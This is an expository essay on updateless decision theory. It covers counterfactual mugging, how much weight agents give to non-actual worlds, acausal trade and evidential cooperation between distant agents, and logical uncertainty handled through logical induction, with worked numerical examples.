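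Updating then looks like a narrowing of concern. Let e(w) be 1 if the agent makes its observation in world w, and 0 if it does not. After updating, the expected utility of a policy π is

**Σ P(w) × e(w) × U(w, π) ÷ Σ P(w) × e(w), each sum taken over all worlds w**

The policy usually does not affect whether the agent makes the observation. The divisor is then the same for every policy, and dropping it does not change their ranking. This leaves the updateless sum, but with zero weight on worlds without the observation. An agent that updates on tails therefore makes the same choices as an updateless agent that is indifferent to the heads world. Similarly, Fallenstein explains that updating on one's own existence amounts to indifference about what happens in worlds where one does not exist as a conscious observer.

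A refuser might welcome this, since it turns his supposed mistake into a preference. Fallenstein thinks that hardly anyone has the preference, and offers a case in which it leads to a strange choice. Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a button that does nothing except hurt you slightly. It explains that it would have given you the button in only two situations. Either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you would not. Suppose that the two fates were equally likely, that Omega predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, that humanity's survival is worth 1,000,000 and that the pain costs 1:

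| Method of evaluation | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Update on having the button | 989,999 | 10,000 |
| Use the prior, ignoring worlds where you have no button | 494,999.5 | 5,000 |
| Use the prior, counting every world | 499,999.5 | 500,000 |

Pressing the button saves no one, because your disposition to press affects only whether you get the button in the good future or the bad one, and whether you then suffer for it. The updating agent and the indifferent agent both press anyway. You would want to do the same only if you didn't care at all about a version of yourself whose life was the same as yours until five seconds ago, when Omega did not hand it a button.

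Fallenstein adds that the indifference is an odd device if it is only meant to represent updating. Adding 10 to all of an agent's utilities normally changes none of its choices, but it can change them when the agent's decision determines whether it will exist and worlds without the agent count as 0. If the world where the agent exists has a utility of −5, the agent prefers not to exist. Adding 10 raises that utility to 5 but leaves worlds without the agent at 0, so the agent then prefers to exist.

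Agents who press the button both update and treat their own choice as evidence of humanity's fate. The case counts against that combination. A causal decision theorist who updates would not press, because pressing does nothing for humanity and is harmful whatever has happened. The case therefore does not establish Fallenstein's conclusion that trying to update is hopeless in general.

### Whether any weights will do

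If weights express concern, it may seem that nobody can get them wrong. One of Dai's readers asked why he should not adopt a "wishful-thinking prior" and care only about worlds in which everything goes his way. Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning $1,000,000, so its expected value is ten cents. Someone who gives half of his concern to worlds where his ticket wins will value it at $500,000. He can do this without making a logical error, even if he knows the odds printed on the ticket.

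Dai replied that people don't care this way. He asked readers whether they would put all their money into lottery tickets if shown a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. Readers who wouldn't already care more about simple, orderly worlds. He also argued that people can't adopt new weights because they would be pleasant to have, any more than they can make life better by deciding to assign everything infinite utility. Dai leaves the choice of weights to moral philosophy, where arguments exist but are weaker than in the theory of rationality. This is a fair answer to someone tempted by wishful thinking, but it gives no reason to change to a person who really does care only about the worlds where he wins.

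The critics in the discussion of *I like simplicity but not that much* (2014) worry instead that caring weights can rescue any theory. Someone might believe that the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere, and also that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. When challenged, he could say that he cares most about the copies of himself who live near such teapots. A defender of caring weights who prefers simple worlds makes the same move. One critic predicted that if somebody proved that an objective measure favours simplicity, the defender would gladly go back to valuing all worlds equally. The defender agreed that he would give up his own weights for the objective ones. If so, his weights seem to have been a substitute for a belief he could not justify.

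Another contributor to the discussion thought there was a limit on how eccentric anyone's concern could be, because a human brain holds a finite amount of information. If a program of k bits can compute a person's weights, the universal prior gives each world at least roughly 2⁻ᵏ times the weight that person gives it. But this limit is loose, since the factor is about 10⁻³⁰ when k = 100, and a short program could compute the wishful gambler's weights too.

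### Caring less about the worlds that were lost

An agent might also care about a lost world somewhat less than about the actual one. Dai raised this possibility because full updatelessness seemed to him hard to reconcile with selfishness. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), he describes an agent that begins by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. Once it has seen tails, it no longer cares about its counterpart who saw heads, so it refuses to pay Omega.

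Such an agent will want to stop its values from changing. Dai gives a similar example in the comments. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other. Beforehand, the egoist hopes that the copy will choose the two units, but a copy who is still an egoist will take the one. If such an agent could rewrite itself, it would freeze its current values. A human might instead see the narrowing as a mistake and try to undo it, but anyone who went back to their values from before the first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Dai did not know which to recommend.

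An agent can also give the non-actual world partial weight. Suppose that after tails it multiplies the weight of the heads world by d, a number from 0 to 1. It updates fully at d = 0 and is updateless at d = 1. The coin is fair, so the two weights of 0.5 cancel, and the agent pays if d times the reward is greater than the cost. In the standard problem, the reward is $10,000 and the cost is $100, so the agent pays if d is above 0.01. Dai's variant lowers the reward to $101, so d must be above 100/101, or about 0.99.

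| d | Value of paying for a $10,000 reward | Value of paying for a $101 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$100 | −$100 |
| 0.005 | −$50 | −$99.50 |
| 0.5 | $4,900 | −$49.50 |
| 1 | $9,900 | $1 |

Paying $100 when the reward is $10,000 therefore shows only that someone cares at least a little about the heads world. The smaller reward of $101 is a much stricter test, but only if Omega is almost infallible. When Omega predicts correctly with probability q, paying raises the expected reward on heads by (2q − 1) times the full reward. At q = 0.99 that increase is $98.98, which is less than the $100 payment, so even a fully updateless agent should refuse.

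An agent with partial concern is still inconsistent over time. Before the toss it weighs both outcomes equally, so it would like to bind itself to accept the $101 offer, which has an expected value of 50 cents, but after tails it refuses. But its losses are limited. With d = 0.5 and a price of $100, it refuses rewards of up to $200, so it forgoes at most $50 of expected gain on any one offer, whereas an agent that updates fully can forgo any amount.

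A fraction such as 0.5 is easy to understand as a degree of concern, since most people care about strangers, though less than about themselves. It makes little sense as a belief, since the agent knows that the coin landed tails, or as a measure of reality, since a world doesn't become half as real when somebody looks at a coin. Dai also suggested that only the self-regarding part of an agent's values might change with observation. Such an agent would pay full value for a reward that went to charity on heads, but less for one that it would keep.

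### Agents with different priors

People who start with different priors and update on the same observations often come to agree. This was part of the original appeal of the universal prior, whose predictions approach those of any prior in a broad class given enough evidence. Updateless agents also come to act alike where only the actual world is at stake, but evidence need not make them agree on how much weight to give worlds they both know did not happen.

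Suppose that Ann and Ben both meet Omega and see tails. Beforehand, each thought they might instead meet No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Ann gave this a probability of 0.1, and Ben gave it 0.5. By Ann's prior, a policy of paying is worth $4,455 and one of refusing is worth $1,000, so she pays. By Ben's prior, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000, so he refuses. They agree that No-mega did not appear, and they may agree about everything else in the actual world.

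If the weights are past beliefs, one of the two may have had less reasonable expectations than the other, though it is hard to say by what standard, since the expectations come before all evidence. If the weights measure reality, at least one of the two is mistaken about how real the No-mega worlds are, and no experiment will show which. If the weights measure concern, the disagreement is ethical, and neither has to be mistaken.

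One critic of caring weights found this hard to accept. He imagined a society divided over which simplicity prior to use, and therefore over what a huge particle collider would show. After the results, the losing side could say that they turned out to live in a more complicated world than the ones they cared about most, and that they had never predicted otherwise. The experiment would not settle their disagreement with the winners, which is a serious problem if the weights are supposed to guide science as well as choice. Ann and Ben's quarrel is different, because it concerns only worlds that neither of them will ever observe. If they differ only in how much they care about each world, more evidence will not help, but each may be able to concede in the worlds that matter less to them in return for concessions in the worlds that matter more.

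## Cooperation between agents with different goals in different possible worlds

An updateless agent that pays Omega after tails does so for its own sake, since it would have received the $10,000 on heads. Similar reasoning can lead it to help somebody else. Suppose a stranger with different goals would have been in charge if the coin had landed the other way, and would have done the agent a favour provided that the agent would do one in return. Judging by its prior, the agent may then expect to gain from doing the favour in the world it is in, although the stranger can never repay it there. LessWrong's entry *Acausal trade* uses that name for exchanges between agents that cannot interact.

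### A trade across a coin toss

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two strangers inherits a large estate. In world 1, which has prior weight p, the coin lands heads and the estate goes to agent A, who wants as much woodland as possible. In world 2, which has prior weight 1 − p, the coin lands tails and the estate goes to agent B, who wants as much meadow as possible. Each agent cares about the land in both worlds but controls it in only one.

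The estate has a marsh that would make poor woodland but excellent meadow. In world 1, A can turn it into meadow, which sets A's goal back by 1 and advances B's by 3. B can do A the same kind of favour in world 2 by planting trees on a stony hillside where grass would grow badly. We write c for the giver's loss from a favour and g for the other side's gain.

A has to choose between a policy of giving on heads and a policy of refusing. Let b₁ be the probability that B would plant trees on the hillside if A's policy is to give, and b₀ the probability if A's policy is to refuse. Compared with a world in which nobody does any favours, A's two policies are worth:

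**EU(give) = (1 − p) × b₁ × g − p × c**

**EU(refuse) = (1 − p) × b₀ × g**

Now let r = b₁ − b₀, which measures how far B's gift depends on A's policy. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that A should give if

**(1 − p) × r × g > p × c**

With a fair coin, p is 0.5. If B would plant the trees with probability 0.9 when A's policy is to give and 0.1 when it is to refuse, then r is 0.8. The left side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so giving is better by 0.7. The advantage shrinks as r falls:

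| r | Expected gain in world 2 | Expected cost in world 1 | Advantage of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A has no reason to give just because B is generous. If B would plant the trees with probability 0.9 whatever A's policy was, A could expect 1.35 from B whether or not it turned the marsh into meadow, and doing so would only make A worse off.

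The same inequality applies to counterfactual mugging, where Omega's reliability as a predictor determines r. Unlike Omega, which wants nothing from the arrangement, B has its own goal and will take part only if B gains too.

An agent A that updates on heads sets p to 1. The left side of the inequality is then 0 and the right side is 1, so A refuses. If B also updates, B refuses on tails, and they miss a trade that both would have accepted before the toss.

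### What the parties need to have in common

B's condition for giving mirrors A's. If the coin is biased, the party whose world is more likely may lose by swapping equal favours, but the two can adjust how much each gives. Suppose A can convert any part of the marsh, giving up an amount a to add 3a to B's goal, while B gives up b to add 3b to A's. If r is the same for both, A gains when (1 − p) × r × 3b > p × a, and B gains when p × r × 3a > (1 − p) × b. Multiplying the two conditions cancels p, a and b and leaves 9r² > 1. Some trade is therefore possible whenever r is above 1/3, however biased the coin is. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.8, for example, A could give up 0.2 and B could give up 1. A would then expect to gain 0.48 and lose 0.16, and B to gain 0.384 and lose 0.2.

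This works only because A and B use the same p. Suppose instead that each gives its own world a weight of 0.9. With r at 0.8, each will trade only if the other spends at least 3.75 times as much, so no trade satisfies both. Their priors need not be identical, but each must give enough weight to the world that the other controls. If each thought the other's world more likely, trade would be easier than with a shared prior.

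The parties must also be able to work out each other's policies, since otherwise r is close to 0. They can do this if they are similar. The entry on acausal trade credits Gary Drescher with a version in which the agents are alike enough for each to guess what the other will do from facts about itself. It also allows for trade between dissimilar agents who may not know whether the other exists. These agents have to infer from their general picture of the world which other agents might exist and how they make decisions.

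*Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects that the usual talk of two agents modelling each other is badly misleading, because there are more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe and no one has a description of any particular one. This is a serious problem for trade with an arbitrary being in an arbitrary world, but less so in the story of the estate, where A knows who would have inherited on tails. In intermediate cases, an agent might be able to predict what broad classes of agents would do without modelling any individual agent, but its estimate of r should then be modest.

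Even if two agents model each other accurately, their policies may not determine what they do. Suppose A's policy is to give if and only if B would give, and B's is to give if and only if A would. These policies are consistent with both agents giving and with both refusing.

Lastly, the parties have to settle on the same terms. With a fair coin and r = 0.8, if A spends 1, both sides gain as long as B spends between about 0.42 and 2.4. A would like B to spend 2.4, and B would like to spend 0.42. Because they cannot negotiate, they need a Schelling point, meaning terms that each would choose alone, expecting the other to choose the same.

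*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) argues that the Nash bargaining solution could serve as a rule for choosing a deal. The solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If r is 1 and each party can spend at most 1, the solution is for both to spend 1, which gives each an expected gain of 1 and a product of 1. If B spent only 0.5, A's expected gain would be 0.25 and B's 1.25, for a product of about 0.31.

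The rule requires an assumption about what would happen without a deal, and a party may be able to get better terms by making that outcome worse for the other. For example, B might resolve to cut down the trees already on the estate unless A gave generously. Treutlein shows that if bargaining starts from such threats, a party can end up worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. He leaves open which starting point the parties should use.

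### A deal over the size of the universe

In 2014 Wei Dai gave an example of a trade that depends on how much computation the universe can support. Two people, Tom and Eve, think it equally likely that the universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ operations or at least 3^^^3, a number far too large to write out. Tom is a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being across all lives and cares about distant future lives almost as much as present ones. Eve is an egoist who prefers to have things soon. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the lower figure is correct, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if the higher one is.

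Eve's expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000, or $450,000. Tom gains if a dollar is worth more than ten times as much to him in the large universe as in the small one. He thinks it is worth far more than that, because a dollar in the large universe might slightly raise the chance of a future with an immense number of good lives.

This would not seem strange if Tom and Eve had signed a contract. Dai asked what follows without one, and applied the idea to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Delegates who think like Tom would trade their votes in a small universe for votes in a large one. According to Dai, the best current guess is that our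 universe is small. In that case, the delegates who care most about astronomical waste, the loss of all the worthwhile lives that unused stars and galaxies could support, would have traded their votes away, so it seems the person should now care little about it.

Dai reported that he still seemed to care about astronomical waste. Either his parliament had not been meeting when the question was open, or his delegates had not been clever enough to make the deal. He asked whether he should act as if they had made it, and whether the delegates should start making such deals now, since some uncertainty about cosmology remains.

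Tom is a total utilitarian, so even in a small universe he thinks the far future matters most. Without the deal, he would keep his $1 million and spend it there. One reader thought updateless reasoning was unnecessary here, because a philanthropist who splits her money between present needs and the far future will shift it towards present needs when she learns that the universe is small and the far future offers less. That is true of someone with mixed concerns, but not of a total utilitarian like Tom.

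The same reader also doubted whether the person would keep the other half of the bargain. In a large universe, she would have to sacrifice comfort and money for the long term on a scale that human beings may be unable to sustain. This lowers r in the two-world model. Having a single person carry out either half of the bargain does not guarantee a high r, because a person who cannot rely on herself is in much the same position as A facing an unreliable stranger.

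Another reply to Dai is that a person should be bound only by deals that the delegates would have made earlier with today's evidence. Delegates who think like Tom would have gained nothing by trading away their votes if they had known that the universe was small, so they would have made no deal. This removes the puzzle, but it also removes the gain that every delegate expected from the deal, which makes the reply hard to distinguish from ordinary updating. Dai also pointed out that if moral theories cannot trade, the parliament may choose an option that every theory considers worse than an available alternative.

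Dai knew of no specific argument against acting on the imagined deal, but he found the conclusion counterintuitive, thought that UDT might be wrong, and noted that nobody knew what it implied for creatures like us. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), he restated the argument and conceded that a total utilitarian might reject it "for various reasons", but suggested that such a person could instead look for ways to influence larger universes, for instance ones that contain simulations of ours. Those universes would exist and our actions could affect them, so this would not be a trade with a world that failed to come about. Dai returned to the 2014 argument in a later comment under *How big is the cosmic endowment*, where he says that when he reads bad news, he often tells himself that at least we are not in a much bigger or richer universe.

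The size of the universe is a physical fact, so both possibilities are ordinary possible worlds. This leaves open whether similar deals can depend on a mathematical fact.

### Insurance against never existing

Tom and Eve were alive while the outcome was still uncertain. Suppose instead that the coin toss decided which of A and B would ever be born. A has existed only in the heads world, so A could never have wanted protection against tails.

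Armstrong (2017), in the post series *Acausal trade*, argues that this makes a decisive difference. An agent that foresees Newcomb's problem or counterfactual mugging can profit by changing its decision procedure beforehand. Armstrong thinks a reasonable agent will normally have done this in time, but no agent can make the change before it exists.

Armstrong imagines Omega telling you that there was an even chance you would have been born with radically different values, which you consider stupid. You may feel no desire to serve those values now. Armstrong argues that you would be right, since you could not have profited from agreeing to serve them at any moment of your life. He concludes that insurance against not existing always comes too late, because only agents that already exist can take it out. An agent that refuses this insurance will also never regret refusing, so it would have no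 reason to change its mind later.

Armstrong allows three exceptions. If someone simulated both possible agents before creating either, the simulations could benefit from making a deal, and an agent that was unsure whether it was one of them might have reason to agree. A large network of agents might punish anyone who did not honour such deals. Finally, the worlds in which you were never born might be real, and you might care about what happens in them. In that case, he says, the deal is no different from acausal trade with distant parts of our own universe.

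The objection is strong against defenses of UDT that appeal to what an agent would have wanted at an earlier time, because there is no earlier time in this case. It is weaker if the prior measures how much an agent cares about each world. If A cares about woodland in world 2, then B's trees are a benefit by A's own values, even though A could never have waited for the result of the toss. Armstrong would reply that A gets this benefit only if world 2 exists. An updateless agent does not require world 2 to exist, so the dispute again depends on what the weight on a non-actual world measures.

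In the introduction to *Acausal trade*, Armstrong sets aside trade before existence, but warns that including it could radically change the subject. If agents accepted insurance of this kind, every possible agent would be a party to the agreement, whether or not it came to exist. Each would work for a single mixture of all their goals, weighted by the prior, instead of mainly for its own. Someone who finds the trade over the estate attractive might still hesitate to accept this, especially since it is hard to say what the prior should be.

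### Trading with distant agents who exist

A similar kind of cooperation involves only agents that actually exist. The universe may be large enough to contain many civilisations too far apart ever to affect one another. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argues that we should cooperate with some of their inhabitants, an idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

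It builds on a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people who think alike each send in a C or a D, without communicating. Each C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. A player gets $5 more by sending D, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if they all send C and only $5 if they all send D. A player who regards her own choice as strong evidence about the others' choices has reason to send C.

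Oesterheld thinks we are in a similar position. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world with very little of it left. She could reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to her, or create something that distant agents with other values would rate at 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may live in a world full of art and misery, and could relieve the misery while giving up little of what she values. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

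Treutlein turns this into a condition for mutual gain. He sorts agents into types, according to their values and circumstances, and assumes that the contributions of different agents simply add up. With many agents and two types, cooperation benefits an agent of type 1 if

**p(2 | 1) × G ≥ p(1 | 1) × L**

Here p(2 | 1) is the probability that a type 1 agent assigns to another agent being type 2, and p(1 | 1) is the probability it assigns to another agent being type 1. G is how much one cooperating type 2 agent adds to type 1's goal, and L is how much one type 1 agent gives up by cooperating. The losses of other type 1 agents count because they share the agent's goal and will cooperate too. For example, if a type 1 agent expects three quarters of the others to be its own type, G must be at least three times L.

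The formula has the same form as A's condition for giving on heads with r set to 1, but the probabilities differ in meaning. In Treutlein's model they are an agent's beliefs about other agents who exist, formed after it has taken account of its own type, whereas in the two-world model they are weights from before the toss, and one of the two agents' worlds is non-actual. An evidential decision theorist who updates on everything she sees can therefore cooperate with distant agents, though she would refuse to turn the marsh into meadow. Armstrong's objection about insurance does not apply to Treutlein's model, since both sides exist and both can benefit.

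If the universe is large enough, the two cases may overlap. Somewhere far away, a toss like the one for A's estate may have landed tails and put an agent like B in charge. A would then have an actual partner and could trade without caring about non-actual worlds.

The gains from cooperation shrink quickly if suitable partners are scarce. Suppose that an agent who raises another's utility by x lowers its own by x²/2, and that each agent thinks the other exists with probability q. Each will raise the other's utility by q, lose q²/2, and expect q × q in return, for a net gain of q²/2. That is 1/2 when q is 1 but only 1/8 when q is 1/2, because each partner is less likely to exist and gives less. Treutlein credits Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease", and finds much the same effect when the benefit of resources grows with their square root, but a slower fall in the gains when it grows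 with their logarithm.

Agreeing on terms is no easier for agents who exist. Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions, with weights that give everyone the same expected gain. Treutlein proves that the cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. But he warns that some popular ways of putting different agents' utilities on a common scale can leave a party worse off than if it had not cooperated. With three or more parties, a subgroup may also do better by making a separate deal, and cooperation between two parties can harm a third.

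### What updatelessness adds

Evidential cooperation is fragile because it relies on players not knowing what the others will choose. In one of Oesterheld's variations on the donation game, a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction reads your card and tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will send D. Your choice is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so if you update, you will send D as well and get $7 instead of $2. But he has told all the players something similar, so nearly everyone sends D for the same reason, and they do worse than they would have without the forecasts.

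An updateless player sends C even after hearing the bad news. If the forecast is right, this costs her $5. She accepts the loss because, by her prior, players who reason as she does would all follow the same policy, and a policy of cooperating whatever the postal worker says makes such a forecast unlikely.

Learning about the stakes can similarly undermine cooperation. Oesterheld describes two agents who will each receive two buttons controlling a distant cake machine and can press only one. The first button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20 per cent more cake to the other agent. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. The machine makes only one flavour, and the agents will find out which when the buttons arrive.

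Suppose that the flavours are equally likely, that the selfish button sends one unit of cake, and that a unit is worth 2 to an agent who prefers that flavour and 1 to one who does not. Agent 1 can then expect:

| Arrangement | If vanilla | If strawberry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to itself | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavour | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

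Agent 2's figures are the same with the flavours reversed. Before they know the flavour, both agents prefer the last arrangement. Once agent 1 learns that the machine makes vanilla, it would get nothing from that arrangement, so if it updates, it will want to swap cake instead. Updateless agents keep to the last arrangement. This trade across two worlds is between agents who both exist, and it raises each agent's expected gain over selfishness from 0.3 to 0.7.

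Oesterheld doubts that being updateless makes much practical difference to cooperation across the universe. We know so little about distant civilisations that we are unlikely to learn from any single discovery which values gain from a compromise and which lose. He still recommends becoming updateless before encountering any information that would show this.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a discussion of his paper, is more sceptical. It illustrates updateless compromise with two brothers sharing a pizza. Before knowing who would be hungrier, both might have agreed that the hungrier one should get more, so perhaps the less hungry brother should now accept a smaller share. But people deciding whether to cooperate with distant agents have no obvious point in the past at which they knew nothing about where they would end up. Even someone who has thought little about this will have a hunch about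 whether his values stand to gain. If he becomes updateless because his hunch is favourable, he has no reason to expect the same of agents whose hunches are unfavourable.

The difficulty also affects two-world trade. Suppose A adopts a policy of giving, but only after noticing that its prior makes the terms attractive. A's choice is then weak evidence of what B would do if B found the terms unattractive. A could try to go back to a prior from before it had any hunch that the terms were attractive, but it would then have less information about who B is, what B wants and how B decides.

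## Probabilities for mathematics and worlds where it is false

The trade over the estate and the deal between Tom and Eve each involved two possible worlds. Two agents could make a similar deal over the millionth digit of pi, with one in control if the digit is odd and the other if it is even. But the digit is the same in every possible world. If it is odd, then a "world" in which it is even is logically impossible, meaning that its description makes some false statement of mathematics or logic true. An updateless agent can weigh such a world only if there is a sensible way to give it a probability and an answer to what would happen in it.

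### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

Someone who has not looked up or calculated the millionth digit of pi will usually think it as likely to be odd as even. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call this logical uncertainty and contrast it with uncertainty about empirical facts. In their example, a computer runs a program you know. You may be unsure what it will output because its input depends on a coin toss you did not see, in which case you have to look at the coin to find out. Or you may be unsure because the program calculates a distant digit of pi and you have not had time to work it out, in which case you can find out just by thinking.

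Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is odd. In classical logic every statement implies a provable one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is odd. "The digit is odd" must then be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If the digit is even, "the digit is odd" must have probability 0 by the same argument. An agent that obeys the rules can therefore never assign it a probability of one half, even if the agent has done no calculation. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

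The usual defence of these rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In mathematics this standard is too strict, because ignorance alone can lead someone to accept such bets. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit of pi can offer an even bet on the wrong answer to a customer who hasn't, and be certain to win. To be safe from every such bookmaker, she would have to know every mathematical truth. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, complained in 1967 that the theory would require a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi to calculate it first, even if that cost more than the prize.

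Yet people's guesses about mathematics are not arbitrary. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observes that we give a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, although nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in the long run. Mathematicians similarly assign a probability of 1/ln N to a large number N being prime before testing any divisors. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is about 1 in 230.

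### Impossible worlds

One way to allow such guesses is to let the agent consider more worlds. In the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's earlier analysis, a person knows something if it is true in every possible world that fits what she knows. Mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, so she would know all of mathematics. In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), Hintikka avoided this result by including worlds that look possible to her because she has not found the contradiction in them.

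Ian Hacking had already done something similar for probability in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). For Hacking's reasoner, a statement counts as possible until she knows that it is false. She may know p, and know that p implies q, without having inferred q. The rule about implication applies to her only once she has noticed the implication.

Barton Lipman brought the idea into decision theory in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999). Suppose an agent pays $50 for a certificate worth $100 if the millionth digit of pi is odd. The certificate is logically equivalent either to $100 or to nothing, so an agent that saw every implication would never value it at $50. Lipman showed that, under weak conditions, one can still describe an agent that pays $50 as maximising expected utility if some of the worlds it considers are impossible.

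The uncertainty about the digit is then much like the uncertainty about the drawers of the cabinet. The agent gives weight 0.5 each to a world where the digit is odd and a world where it is even. One of these worlds is logically impossible, but the agent does not yet know which. An agent that updates will calculate the digit, drop the impossible world and rescale the other's weight to 1. The weights it had before the calculation are its logical prior. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss is called a logical coin.

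If impossible worlds are allowed, the agent can answer one half, but it has no reason to. It could be 90 per cent sure that the millionth digit is a 3 without breaking any of Hacking's rules, as long as it had not noticed an implication that conflicted with this. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same complaint about proposals that apply the rule on implication only after somebody has proved the implication, because these proposals do not settle what the probabilities should be before then.

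### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by treating them as prices in a market. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, calls it a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures". A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If a share in "the millionth digit of pi is odd" is priced at 50 cents, the reasoner gives that statement a probability of one half and will buy or sell shares at that price. A theorem prover slowly produces proofs in the background, and the reasoner sets new prices every day.

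Traders try to make money from these prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem prover proves the statement on the tenth day. Before then the trader has spent at most $4.50. By the hundredth day he has spent $50 on shares worth $100, and his profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. This trader exploits the market, meaning that his possible gains are unlimited while his possible losses are bounded. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit them. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

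A trader can profit without knowing whether the digit is odd or even. If shares in "odd" cost 20 cents and shares in "even" cost 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 and together pay $10 whatever the digit is. A trader's shares therefore have to be valued before the relevant proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues do this by checking what the shares would be worth in every "world" that fits the theorems proved so far. A world is any assignment of true and false to statements that treats words such as "and", "or" and "not" consistently, even if it contains mathematical contradictions that the theorem prover has not yet found. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that prices in a market that paid out only on proofs would reflect a statement's provability, whereas using worlds allows a statement that nobody can prove or refute to have a probability between 0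 and 1.

The main theorem is that a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. According to a rough explanation in a comment under Yuan's article, the program simulates all the efficient traders and combines them, with suitable weights, into one big trader. It then looks for prices at which the big trader would not buy or sell anything. Such prices exist because the rules allow traders to change their orders only gradually as prices change. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable for the statement "this statement costs less than 50 cents today".

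A program of this sort learns patterns long before it can prove them. If no efficient method can predict the digits of pi, its price on day n for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, because otherwise a trader could profit by betting on digit after digit. The price for "the nth digit is odd" likewise approaches 50 cents. This supports the ordinary guess only for a long run of digits, since the theorem doesn't determine the price for the millionth digit on any particular day. The program is also far too slow for practical use.

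### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as Cousin_it, replaced the coin toss in Nesov's problem with a logical coin in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, adapting an example of Wei Dai's. Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The agent has to choose a way of deciding before it can calculate the digit. By the time Omega asks for the money, the agent has enough computing power to check, and it finds that the digit is even.

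If the logical prior gives even and odd a probability of one half each, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with the ordinary coin. People disagree about whether the agent should stick to that policy when it can see a proof that the digit is even.

The weights need not be equal. Another version of the problem uses the first digit of 2^65,536, a number nearly 20,000 digits long that begins with a 2. Omega asks for $10 because this digit is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given $9 to an agent that pays when asked. Benford's law, a rule of thumb that very large numbers of this sort tend to begin with low digits, makes an odd first digit about 61 per cent likely. Paying is then worth about 0.61 × $9 − 0.39 × $10, or roughly $1.60. But the agent must use the probability it would assign before working out the digit, because afterwards it would be certain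 in either world whether the digit is odd or even.

### What would the agent have done?

A reader of Slepnev's post, jacobt, objected that the problem is not well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega must decide whether to hand over $10,000 based on what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit is even. But an agent that verifies the digit properly will find that it is odd. The ordinary coin doesn't raise this difficulty, because Omega can give an accurate model of the agent the information that the coin landed tails, and the model won't run into a contradiction however carefully it checks.

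jacobt considered two ways around this. If the agent doesn't check, Omega can simply tell it that the digit is even and see whether it pays. The question then has a definite answer, but Slepnev's agent does check. Alternatively, Omega could ask what the agent would do if its calculation malfunctioned and returned "even". An agent that took this possibility seriously would have to doubt its own arithmetic whenever Omega asked for money. It might then pay because it was unsure that the digit really was even, and the problem was supposed to be about an agent that is sure.

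Another reader suggested looking inside the agent's program. Perhaps one part calculates whether the digit is odd or even, and another uses the result to decide whether to pay. Omega can examine the second part separately to see what it does with the result "even". Nesov had earlier proposed a similar method, in which Omega replaces the calculation with the answer it wants to test and runs the altered program.

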